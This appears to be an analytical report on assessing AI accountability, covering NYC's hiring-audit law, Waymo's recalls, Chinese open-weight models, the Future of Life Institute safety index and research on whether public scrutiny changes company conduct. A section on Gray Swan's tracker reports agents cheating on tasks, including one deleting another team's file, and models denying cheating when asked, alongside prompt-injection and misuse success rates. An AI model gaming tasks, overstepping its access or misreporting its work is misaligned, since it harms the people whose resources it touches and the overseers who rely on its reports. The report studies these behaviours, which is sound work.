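A New York City law lets outsiders check employers' conduct without relying on a survey. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and post a summary online. They must also tell applicants that they use such a tool.

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes the most direct test so far. In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed employers to ask what the students had missed. They found audits posted by 18 employers (5%) and notices posted by 13 (3%). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell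 students, so it may not represent other employers, such as those that hire warehouse workers.

#### Why a missing audit can be lawful

The study can't show that 95% of the employers broke the law, because an employer needs no audit if it doesn't use such a tool or if its tool falls outside the legal definition. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

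Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties. An employer that gives the software's score a weight of 40% and the résumé and interview 30% each needs an audit. One that gives the score 30% and the résumé and interview 35% each doesn't need an audit, as long as it never lets the score overrule them.

An employer with no posted audit may also be breaking the law. It may be using a covered tool without having heard of the law, or while still looking for an auditor. It may also have completed an audit and decided not to post it. Outsiders usually can't tell these cases from the lawful ones, a situation the study calls "null compliance".

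The true compliance rate depends on how many employers use covered tools, which outsiders don't know. If 20% of the 267 employers used them, about 53 needed an audit, and the 14 that posted one put the compliance rate at about 26%. If half used them, the rate was about 10%. The later study *Applied and Filtered* (2026) calls all 391 employers "covered", but the original evidence doesn't show that all of them were.

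Replies from employers didn't settle the matter. Of the 26 that answered the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City because of the law, so it had no audit to post even though the law had changed its conduct.

#### What the posted audits leave out

The audits that employers did post looked good. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, which US regulators often treat as a reason to look further. An impact ratio compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30% of one group and 40% of the group it selects most often, the first group's ratio is 0.75.

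Selective posting may explain part of this. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. The law has no minimum ratio, but a bad result could help someone sue for discrimination. The fine for one continuing violation can't exceed $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A lawsuit could cost more, so an employer with a bad audit may save money by breaking the law and not posting it.

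An honest audit can also miss discrimination because it covers too little of the hiring process. *Applied and Filtered* examined a public employment agency in Barcelona, where women made up 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired. An audit of those overall figures would have found no significant difference, but the shortlisting ratio between the sexes was 0.79 for mid-salary jobs and 0.76 for full-time jobs.

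#### What the state's auditors found

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department waits for complaints before acting, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's auditors made to the city's hotline never reached the department. A small number of complaints is therefore not evidence that employers were complying.

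The department agreed to most of the recommended changes. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, reports that the department has since gained staff, money and a commissioner with an interest in algorithmic decisions. Repeating the 2023 search would show whether more employers now post audits. Requiring every employer to state publicly whether it uses such a tool, and to explain any claimed exemption, would be much more informative.

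### Waymo's results and its repairs

Audits and policies are at best indirect evidence of whether people get hurt. Waymo, which develops driving software and uses it to run driverless taxis, has much better data on injuries than most companies that deploy AI.

Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 than comparable human drivers would have had, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

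Waymo made this comparison itself and had to choose which human drivers to compare its cars with. Human crash rates vary with the road, the city and the time of day, so a poor choice could make the cars look safer than they are. But even if the human rate Waymo used were twice as high as it should be, the cars would still have 64% fewer crashes (18 against 50). The human rate would have to be more than five times too high for the advantage to disappear. Independent researchers should still repeat the analysis, but it is strong evidence that the cars cause fewer injuries overall.

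An overall rate can hide a particular weakness, though. *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* (Dent, June 2026) reports a recall over software that could send the cars into freeway construction zones at speed. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars that had driven past ramp closure signs.

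The problem came back, and in November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The state called the cars an "imminent hazard". Waymo said nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

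Waymo issued new recalls after the ban, Chen (2026) reported on November 21 in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. The two recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One was for entering closed freeway lanes, and the other for failing to stay stopped when a police officer signaled. One of them still had no fix by the end of November.

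Waymo deserves some credit for the November pause. It had been using freeways in five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Two of those five, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles County, are in California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where no California order applied. However, it had already recalled cars for much the same fault in June. Either the first repair didn't work or it covered too few situations, and Waymo's own checks didn't reveal this before the cars went back on the freeways.

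The injury figures are compatible with the recalls because a car can avoid the ordinary mistakes that cause most injuries and still handle a closed road worse than a human would. The crash comparison may also provide little evidence about freeway driving, since it ended in June and freeways were open to the cars in fewer than half of Waymo's areas. Before Waymo resumes freeway rides, it should publish what its cars must do to pass a test in a closed construction zone, and have someone outside the company watch the test.

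### Choosing a model

A deployer's most important decision may be which model to use. Many American companies now choose Chinese models with open weights. In a joint committee report from November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China call this a growing danger. The report draws on documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

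The companies have good reasons for their choice. The chairmen themselves found that these models are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as capable as the best, and that no American open-weight model matches them on price and performance. Open weights also let a careful deployer test one fixed version and keep using it, whereas the supplier of a hosted model may change or withdraw it.

Running the model on domestic servers also keeps customers' data in the country. Airbnb uses customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the US, partly to summarize about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The committees accepted that this greatly reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China.

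It doesn't remove the risk that the model behaves badly. The chairmen warn that Chinese models' behavior and security can differ in ways that ordinary tests may miss. This concern is reasonable for any model whose developer discloses little, and Alibaba and DeepSeek both scored well below average on the 2025 transparency index. A deployer that can't rely on the developer's testing has to do more of its own, which reduces the savings.

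The other main concern is dependence. The chairmen compare these models to the cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment that Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace. Some new licenses already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. DoorDash estimated it would need six months to replace one Chinese model it had built into a larger system. But a company that has downloaded a model can usually keep running that version, so losing access to the next version would affect it more slowly than losing a hosted service.

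Some of the report's most alarming evidence has little to do with companies that use AI. The report describes an attacker who breached South Korean banks with a tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The attack raises a serious concern about publishing the weights of powerful models, but the attacker could have used the same model whether or not Airbnb used Qwen to answer its guests.

Many of the people arguing about this have an interest in the answer. The committees consulted American frontier developers, which compete with the Chinese ones. On the other side, *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who call the inquiry political and warn that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. Both the costs and the political motive are real, but they don't make the models safe.

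On its own, a model's country of origin is therefore a poor test of how careful a company is. A more useful test is whether the company knows which models it runs, what it tested before using each one, what data and systems each can reach, and how long a replacement would take. DoorDash does fairly well on the first and last of these. It told investigators that it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and it could estimate how long replacing the hardest one would take. But a cheaper model could still do damage, so a full inventory should include every model regardless of cost.

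Keeping such an inventory is harder for companies that buy finished products. Someone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into software without mentioning where it came from. A careful buyer would ask each supplier which model its product is based on and require notice before the supplier changes that model.

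## Using company safety ratings without being misled

A business choosing an AI supplier rarely has time to read every developer's safety framework, system cards and incident reports. Raters read them and reduce them to a grade, which saves the business work but hides many of the raters' choices. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is a good example to examine because the institute publishes enough about its July 2026 edition to show which differences between companies are real and which come from the method.

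### How the institute arrives at a grade

Staff at the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies until June 3, 2026, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. Each indicator covers one practice or result, such as whether a company has a bug bounty or how its model scores on a safety benchmark. Most of the evidence was public, and a survey of the companies filled some of the gaps.

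Seven outside reviewers then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best. They included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode, a youth group that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores with equal weight.

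Within a domain, each reviewer decided how much each indicator mattered. This is sensible, since a controlled trial of bioweapons risk probably deserves more weight than a bug bounty. But two reviewers can reach different grades from the same evidence, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often that happened. The transparency index and the White House pledge study both report how often their scorers agreed.

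Averaging the domains equally also gives their indicators unequal weight. Governance has four indicators and information sharing has ten, so a typical governance indicator counts two and a half times as much as a typical information sharing indicator.

| Company | Score | Grade | Winter 2025 grade | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
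|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
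| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not included | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

The overall letter grades are rounded down. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI's 2.28 becomes a C. Rounding to the nearest grade would give Anthropic a B− and OpenAI a C+, and only Mistral would fail. News reports most often repeated that no company beat a C+ and that three failed, but both findings depend on the rounding rule, so the numerical scores are a better guide.

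### Whether existential safety decides the ranking

The existential safety domain covers how well a company is prepared to control future AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Readers who find that risk speculative may wonder whether it decides the ranking. One way to check is to leave the domain out and average the other five letter grades. For Anthropic, that gives

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 5 = 2.80.

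| Company | Published score | Average of all six letters | Average without existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.80 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 2.26 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 2.14 |

The order stays the same. The domain lowers all three scores by a similar amount because all three companies did badly in it.

Averaging a company's six domain letters gives a lower number than its published score because the institute averages the unrounded domain scores. If it also rounds domain letters down, as the figures suggest, a domain score of 2.65 appears in the table as a C+, which converts back to 2.3. The difference is greatest for weak companies, since an F converts to 0 but can stand for any score up to 0.69.

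Working from the published overall scores avoids most of the rounding in the letter grades. Anthropic's score times six gives a total of 15.96 for its six domains. Its D+ for existential safety represents a score between 1.3 and 1.7, so its other five domains must average between 2.85 and 2.93. The same calculation gives 2.40 to 2.48 for OpenAI and 2.15 to 2.21 for Google DeepMind. These ranges don't overlap, so the three companies stay in the same order when existential safety is left out.

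Weighting the domains differently would hardly change the ranking of these three companies. Anthropic's letter grade is at least as good as OpenAI's in every domain, and OpenAI's is at least as good as Google DeepMind's. The only exception is in risk assessment, where the institute puts OpenAI slightly ahead of Anthropic, but rounding gives them the same letter.

The order lower in the ranking is less stable. Z.ai is 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud in the published scores but behind it in the averages of the letter grades, so they are effectively tied. Meta ranks above both, but a buyer who cares mainly about current harms would put it below them.

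### What changed since the winter edition

Eight of the nine companies were also in the December 2025 edition. Since then, Meta's grade has risen, four companies' grades have fallen (OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek), and the other three have stayed the same.

Some of these changes may be tiny. If the winter edition rounded down as well, OpenAI's C+ meant at least 2.30, so its score may have fallen by only 0.02. Meta's may have risen by only 0.03. Z.ai's fell by at least 0.12, xAI's by at least 0.35 and DeepSeek's by at least 0.53.

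The leaders' progress looks better over a longer period. According to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes IEEE Spectrum, Anthropic got a C in the first edition, in 2024. The other five companies got a D+ or lower, and Meta failed. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both risen since then. OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind in the edition announced in *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025) and has stayed ahead in both editions since. But most of the leaders' improvement came before 2026.

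### What can move a grade when conduct hasn't changed

The July edition adds two indicators to the current harms domain, one on how companies respond to major incidents and one on military use. Suppose a company averaged a C on the domain's seven older indicators and scored zero on the new ones. If all nine counted equally, its domain score would fall from 2.0 to about 1.56, and its overall score would fall by 0.07. That is more than enough to account for OpenAI's smallest possible drop, but much too little to account for xAI's.

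The new indicators also depend heavily on reviewers' judgment. Reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, although five of the other companies were pursuing defense work too. They faulted Google DeepMind for lawsuits over Character.AI, even though Character.AI ran its own product.

The panel changed too. Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance program at Oxford, joined it. If all seven reviewers graded every domain, one new reviewer who was a full letter grade stricter than the rest would lower a company's overall score by 0.14. Each reviewer has more influence in domains with fewer reviewers. Trager may have been stricter or more lenient than average, but outsiders can't correct for this because individual reviewers' grades are confidential.

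Not answering the survey can lower a company's score in two ways. Reviewers have less evidence about its outside testing and whistleblowing, and answering is itself one of the ten indicators for information sharing. The five companies that answered have the five highest scores. But careful companies may be more willing to answer, and Alibaba Cloud scored almost as high as Z.ai without answering, so the survey can't explain the whole pattern. xAI didn't answer for the first time since the index began, which probably lowered its score. But the reviewers also cited Grok's sexualized images, most of which came after the winter edition, so at least part of the drop in xAI's score reflects its conduct.

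Reviewers' expectations may also rise as models get stronger. The grading scales describe absolute standards, but a test that was adequate for last year's model may not be adequate for this year's. Russell seems to consider this important. On the Future of Life Institute's web page, he credits the industry with "good work" on safety but objects that the race to build more capable models "has become more extreme". A falling grade can therefore mean that a company's safety practices stayed the same while its models became more dangerous. This makes the index more useful for judging whether companies are careful enough than for judging whether they have become more careful. The evidence sheets behind the grades are better for the second purpose.

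A grade can also stay the same while a company's conduct changes. The July grades do not reflect OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face that month, its decision to shelve a model in September, or Anthropic's release pause in November.

### Mistakes in the index itself

The index's text and tables disagree in a few places:

- The results chapter gives OpenAI a C+, but the tables give it a C. The C is consistent with how the other scores were rounded.
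- A key finding states that no company exceeds a C− on existential safety. This is true, but the highest grade in the table is a D+, one step lower.
- The methodology summary refers to eight companies and then lists nine. The web version has the right number.
- The recommendations for Alibaba Cloud refer to an absence of reported whistleblowing incidents, while the governance findings cite documented retaliation there against someone who reported a sexual assault.

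Most of these are harmless, but the one about Alibaba Cloud could mislead. A reader who saw only the recommendations would think the company had a clean record on retaliation. For anything important, it's worth checking the detailed findings as well as the summary.

### Comparing the index with other scores

The table shows the index alongside the scores for published frameworks, transparency and the White House pledges. Google's scores for transparency and pledges cover the whole company. Z.ai is missing because none of the other three raters scored it.

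| Company | Safety index, 2026 (out of 4.3) | Frameworks, 2025 | Transparency, 2025 (out of 100) | White House pledges, to the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 46 | In the top four |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 35 | First |
| Google DeepMind or Google | 2.01 | 20% | 41 | In the top four |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 31 | Below the top four |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | Not scored | 26 | Did not sign |
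| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | 14 | Did not sign |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | Not scored | 32 | Did not sign |
| Mistral | 0.33 | Not scored | 18 | Did not sign |

Whether Anthropic or OpenAI ranks higher depends on the rating method. OpenAI did better on the pledges. Anthropic leads the safety index, partly because of governance, and governance also accounts for its one-point lead on frameworks.

Google scores higher than OpenAI only on transparency, which covers data, computing power and other inputs that OpenAI mostly does not disclose. The safety index does not measure these inputs. DeepSeek's results differ between the two ratings for a similar reason. It discloses a fair amount about how it builds its models, which earns it more than twice xAI's transparency score, but the safety reviewers found little to assess in its testing for dangers.

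Agreement between the safety index and the framework scores is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two ratings could have the same gaps. SaferAI supplied the indicators and much of the evidence for the institute's safety frameworks domain, though the institute's reviewers did their own grading.

A few differences are consistent across methods. Anthropic and OpenAI score higher than Meta in all four columns, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all score higher than xAI in the three that include it. Google also scores higher than Meta except on frameworks, where Meta leads by one point. A buyer can reasonably rely on these comparisons, but Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and xAI's lead over DeepSeek are not settled.

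### Rating products as well as policies

All four scores mostly rate companies, but a buyer gets a particular model. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the index doesn't certify how safely individual models perform. A newer rating, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, comes closer to doing that. The security company Gray Swan launched it on December 1, 2026, and it has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan's researchers write the tests and keep the questions private so that developers can't train on them.

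One benchmark measures reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task instead of doing it properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a large file another team was still using. The benchmark has 25 such scenarios, and testers run each variant five times. The score is the average share of runs in which the agent cheated.

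| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | Google DeepMind | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

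The gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models is too small to rank them. An agent that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%, so a single scenario could account for the whole gap. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But an error of that size could not plausibly bring Grok 4.7 level with either company's model, so xAI also lags in how its product behaves.

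Google's results are the best argument for checking the model as well as the company. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated about eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, which had the lowest rate of the newer Google models, at 8.0%. Anthropic's cheating rate also fell, from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5. Buyers can't use a company-level grade to choose between models from the same developer.

Companies also rank differently depending on the hazard. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. A business whose agents read emails from strangers might care more about resistance to this attack than about cheating.

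Low rates on the misuse benchmarks also need careful reading. A single attempt to get help with biological weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 2.9% of the time, against 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. If 50 attempts were independent, an attacker would get past Astra's safeguards at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.971^50 ≈ 77%.

Real attempts aren't independent, so this is only a rough illustration. But Gray Swan found that safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, and developers that ban persistent attackers may be much safer than those that don't.

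News coverage of the tracker can also mislead. Whitehead's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026) states in its headline that open models fare worst. InternetUA's Ukrainian-language article *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst for cheating, but the closed models Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the two highest rates.

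Other tests are less reassuring about the leaders. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks in July. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. Those models were older and the tasks were different, so the results don't contradict Gray Swan's, but they suggest that a model with a low rate on ordinary tasks could still cheat on harder ones.

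Gray Swan has its own conflicts of interest. It sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts. Its co-founder Zico Kolter is on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and OpenAI's models had the four lowest cheating rates. That doesn't show that the results are biased, and Gray Swan publishes its data for free. But outsiders can't rerun a private test, so an independent repetition would be especially valuable.

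### Objections to the index

The most obvious complaint about the Future of Life Institute's index is that the institute also campaigns for AI regulation. It launched a multimillion-dollar campaign in February 2026. When it released the winter edition of the index, its president complained that American AI companies were "less regulated than restaurants" (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). The institute also acknowledges that it wants the index to put pressure on companies' reputations.

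One of the ten indicators for information sharing reflects the institute's own campaigning. It gives companies credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement, which the institute promotes, calling for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. Another gives them credit for answering the institute's survey. A company can have good reasons to refuse both. If all ten indicators counted equally, failing these two instead of getting an A on them would lower a company's score by 0.8 points in the domain and about 0.13 overall. The overall drop is larger than the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but only about a tenth of the gap between Anthropic and Meta.

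The institute responds that unpaid outside reviewers do the grading and that it publishes the evidence they used. Its connections also don't seem to have gotten any company a good grade. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) notes that Elon Musk was an early supporter of the institute, and his company xAI received a failing grade. A bias toward alarm would also tend to lower every company's grade, which would affect the letter grades more than the companies' ranking. So the objection is a good reason to ignore the two indicators and to doubt whether a C really means "inadequate", but not to dismiss the large differences between companies.

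The companies could help by disputing specific grades. After the winter edition, Google DeepMind said it would "continue to innovate on safety and governance at pace with capabilities". xAI sent what seemed to be an automated reply, "Legacy media lies". The American Bazaar quoted OpenAI as saying that it shares its frameworks and evaluations to help raise industry standards. In these replies, none of the companies identified an error that the institute could correct.

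A more serious objection is that the index rewards disclosure over safety. The institute concedes that it often can't tell a company that does little from one that discloses little. Leaving out the information sharing domain doesn't change the order of the top three companies, with their letter grades then averaging 2.40, 1.98 and 1.80. But this only partly answers the objection, because reviewers also rely on disclosure when they grade testing, frameworks and governance.

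The objection applies especially to Chinese companies. The institute tells its reviewers that voluntary commitments are common in the United States, while Chinese companies respond more to binding rules and draft standards. A Chinese developer may therefore see little reason to publish its own framework. But the institute found no binding national rules in China that explicitly address the most severe risks from frontier models, so Chinese law doesn't substitute for a company framework. The low grades for risk assessment seem a fair description of what outsiders can check but a less fair judgment of what the companies do privately.

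Gray Swan's tests provide a partial check, since an agent's cheating rate doesn't depend on how much its developer publishes. OpenAI and Anthropic still did best and xAI still did badly, which suggests that the index measures more than good documentation. Other subjects have no such check. The institute doesn't grade how well companies protect their model weights, because they so rarely disclose it. A buyer worried about theft therefore can't rely even on Anthropic's B for governance. That buyer has to ask the developer directly, and may get a fuller answer under a confidentiality agreement than any rater could publish.

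## Testing whether public scrutiny changed what companies do

People who rate AI companies hope that a published grade will push the companies to behave better. It is hard to show that grades have this effect, because a company facing public criticism usually also faces several other pressures. OpenAI's August 2026 monitoring rules, for example, followed a break-in and a state investigation as well as bad press, and several developers published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Companies rarely explain why they change, and *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) calls the reasons "notoriously difficult" to establish.

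### Four tests of cause

1. Did the change follow the pressure? The clock should start when the company first learned of the criticism, which may be months before the public did.
2. Did similar companies that escaped the criticism change less?
3. Did the change match the criticism? If critics attack a company's security and it responds with a new privacy policy, it probably had other reasons for the policy.
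4. Did the change last once attention moved elsewhere?

The second test is the most informative, because laws, customers and new technology tend to affect a whole industry. It leads to a simple estimate:

effect of scrutiny = change at exposed companies − change at unexposed companies

Suppose companies criticized by a newspaper raise their average score on some measure from 40 to 60, while similar companies that it ignores rise from 40 to 52. The estimated effect of the criticism is 20 − 12 = 8 points. This estimate assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the criticism. It will be too low if the ignored companies also improved because they feared being criticized next.

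Critics also tend to single out the worst performers, and a company with an unusually bad result will often do better the next time by chance alone.

The fourth test mainly helps judge how valuable a change is. If a company drops a practice as soon as public scrutiny ends, it may well have adopted the practice because of that scrutiny.

### An audit that named companies

The clearest study of this kind examined an older AI product, software that guesses from a photograph whether a person is male or female. In May 2017, the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested versions from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii. The products made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men but misclassified up to 35% of darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

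| Company | Named in the first audit? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap between groups, 2017 | Gap between groups, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |

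The gap is a product's error rate for the group it served worst minus its error rate for the group it served best, in percentage points.

The auditors privately sent their findings to the three companies on December 19, 2017, and The New York Times covered the audit on February 9, 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after the private notice, and the other two companies released theirs after about 190 days. IBM could hardly have built that version in the two weeks after the article, so it either acted on the private warning or was already working on a fix.

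The companies also improved most where the audit had criticized them. Error rates fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women and by at most 0.3 for lighter-skinned men, though the systems already made few errors on that group. IBM and Microsoft referred to the audit when they announced their updates.

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is flawed because nobody had tested their products in 2017, but their 2018 results limit how much they could have improved. IBM made the smallest proportional improvement of the three named companies, roughly halving its gap. To match that, Amazon would have had to start with a gap of about 63 points, which means misclassifying darker-skinned women more often than random guessing would. Kairos would have had to start at 45 points, well above the largest gap among the named companies. So both probably improved less than the named companies,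 though nobody can say by how much.

The three named companies may have ended up with smaller gaps because they differed from Amazon and Kairos all along, and with so few companies the pattern could also be luck. If the auditors had picked three of the five companies at random and naming had no effect, there would be a 1 in 10 chance that those three ended up with the three smallest gaps. Amazon and Kairos had also had some exposure, which would tend to hide an effect of naming. The American Civil Liberties Union had tested Amazon's software separately, and Kairos had responded publicly to the first audit. Buolamwini co-wrote both studies, so an independent repetition would have been better.

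#### What happened afterwards

The repairs were narrow. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm.

In June 2020 the companies took much bigger steps. IBM left the market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft refused to sell to police until a federal law was in place. It is hard to credit the first audit for these steps, because they came more than two years after it, during widespread protests for racial equality. Amazon also acted even though that audit hadn't included it.

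The study of face-analysis software from 2018 is good evidence that naming companies can speed up a repair that is cheap and easy to measure. The repair also improved the product, since fewer errors on women's faces meant fewer errors overall. Delaying a model that customers want is a much larger sacrifice, and the study provides little evidence that publicity would be enough to make a developer do it.

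### How a ranking puts pressure on companies

Most AI safety ratings grade policies more than products, so a closer parallel is the index that Ranking Digital Rights has published since 2015, which scores technology and telecommunications companies on how they treat privacy and free expression. The organization's theory, set out in *Our Theory of Change*, is that companies will use the index as a roadmap and that other people will use it to pressure them.

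Kogen, a researcher at Temple University, evaluated the 2018 edition of the index using internal documents and interviews with representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. According to Bommasani and colleagues, Kogen concluded that it had clear influence.

Much of that influence seems to come through campaigners. In Ranking Digital Rights' *Using Data to Support Social Movements*, Kogen explains that journalists often see campaigners as biased, so numbers from a credible outside source help campaigners get journalists' attention. News organizations want evidence of companies misbehaving but have less money to find it themselves. The same data can also support different stories. One interviewee suggested using a falling score to show that a company had grown closer to an authoritarian government.

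But campaigners found the data hard to use. One edition has 58 indicators for 14 companies and 43 services, or tens of thousands of data points, and many campaign groups are small and overworked. They wanted the index's staff to pick out the stories. People who rate AI companies could learn from this, since a campaigner can probably do more with a short list of one company's failures than with an overall grade like C+.

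Kogen's evaluation provides weaker evidence of causation than the face-analysis study. It had no comparison group of unranked companies, and the people Kogen interviewed at ranked companies had reasons to say they took human rights seriously. The organization behind the index also hired Kogen to do the evaluation. Unlike error rates, however, interviews can reveal how pressure comes to affect a company's decisions.

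#### Investors and lasting effects

Investors use the index too. The Investor Alliance for Human Rights has drawn on it in several years of talks with 21 technology companies. In 2021, 176 institutional investors managing more than $9.2 trillion endorsed the alliance's statement on digital rights. That sum includes assets outside technology, so it greatly overstates their influence over technology companies.

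The results since then have been mixed. In 2025 Ranking Digital Rights found that the largest technology platforms had stalled on their main human rights commitments and that some were becoming less transparent. X, formerly Twitter, fell to seventh place after long ranking first. Global Voices' *A decade of digital rights* (2025) reports that X's decline coincided with the company going private and eliminating its human rights team. X published no transparency report in 2022 or 2023.

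X had spent years at the top of a ranking, but that evidently didn't stop its new owner from dropping the practices that had earned the position. This kind of scrutiny depends on people at the company who care about it, such as employees who can argue for a change or shareholders who read the scores, and X had lost many of them.

Some companies slipped, but Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ranking Digital Rights launches 2026 index on telecom giants policies and disclosures* (2026) reports that the telecommunications companies MTN and América Móvil rose from sixth and seventh place to second and third.

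### Evidence from AI developers

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the closest thing to a test of whether public scrutiny changes what AI developers do. In its first edition, in October 2023, ten developers scored an average of 37 out of 100. By May 2024 the average was 58, and all eight developers scored both times had improved, by 19 points on average.

The average score rose by about 21 points from 2023 to 2024, but the rise may not all be a response to the bad grade, because the method also changed. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, while in 2024 the companies sent in reports. The companies used these reports to publish new facts, which added 14.2 points to the average. The other 7 points or so could have come from facts the researchers had missed in 2023, or from the different mix of companies.

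Six of the 14 developers in the 2024 edition were new, which allows a rough version of the second test. If the low grades of 2023 had caused the improvement, the eight developers that received them should have scored clearly higher than the newcomers. They averaged 58.3, and the newcomers 57.5. The newcomers may have been more open to begin with, so this doesn't rule out an effect from the grades. But a request to fill in a report, which both groups received, seems to have mattered more than an earlier bad grade.

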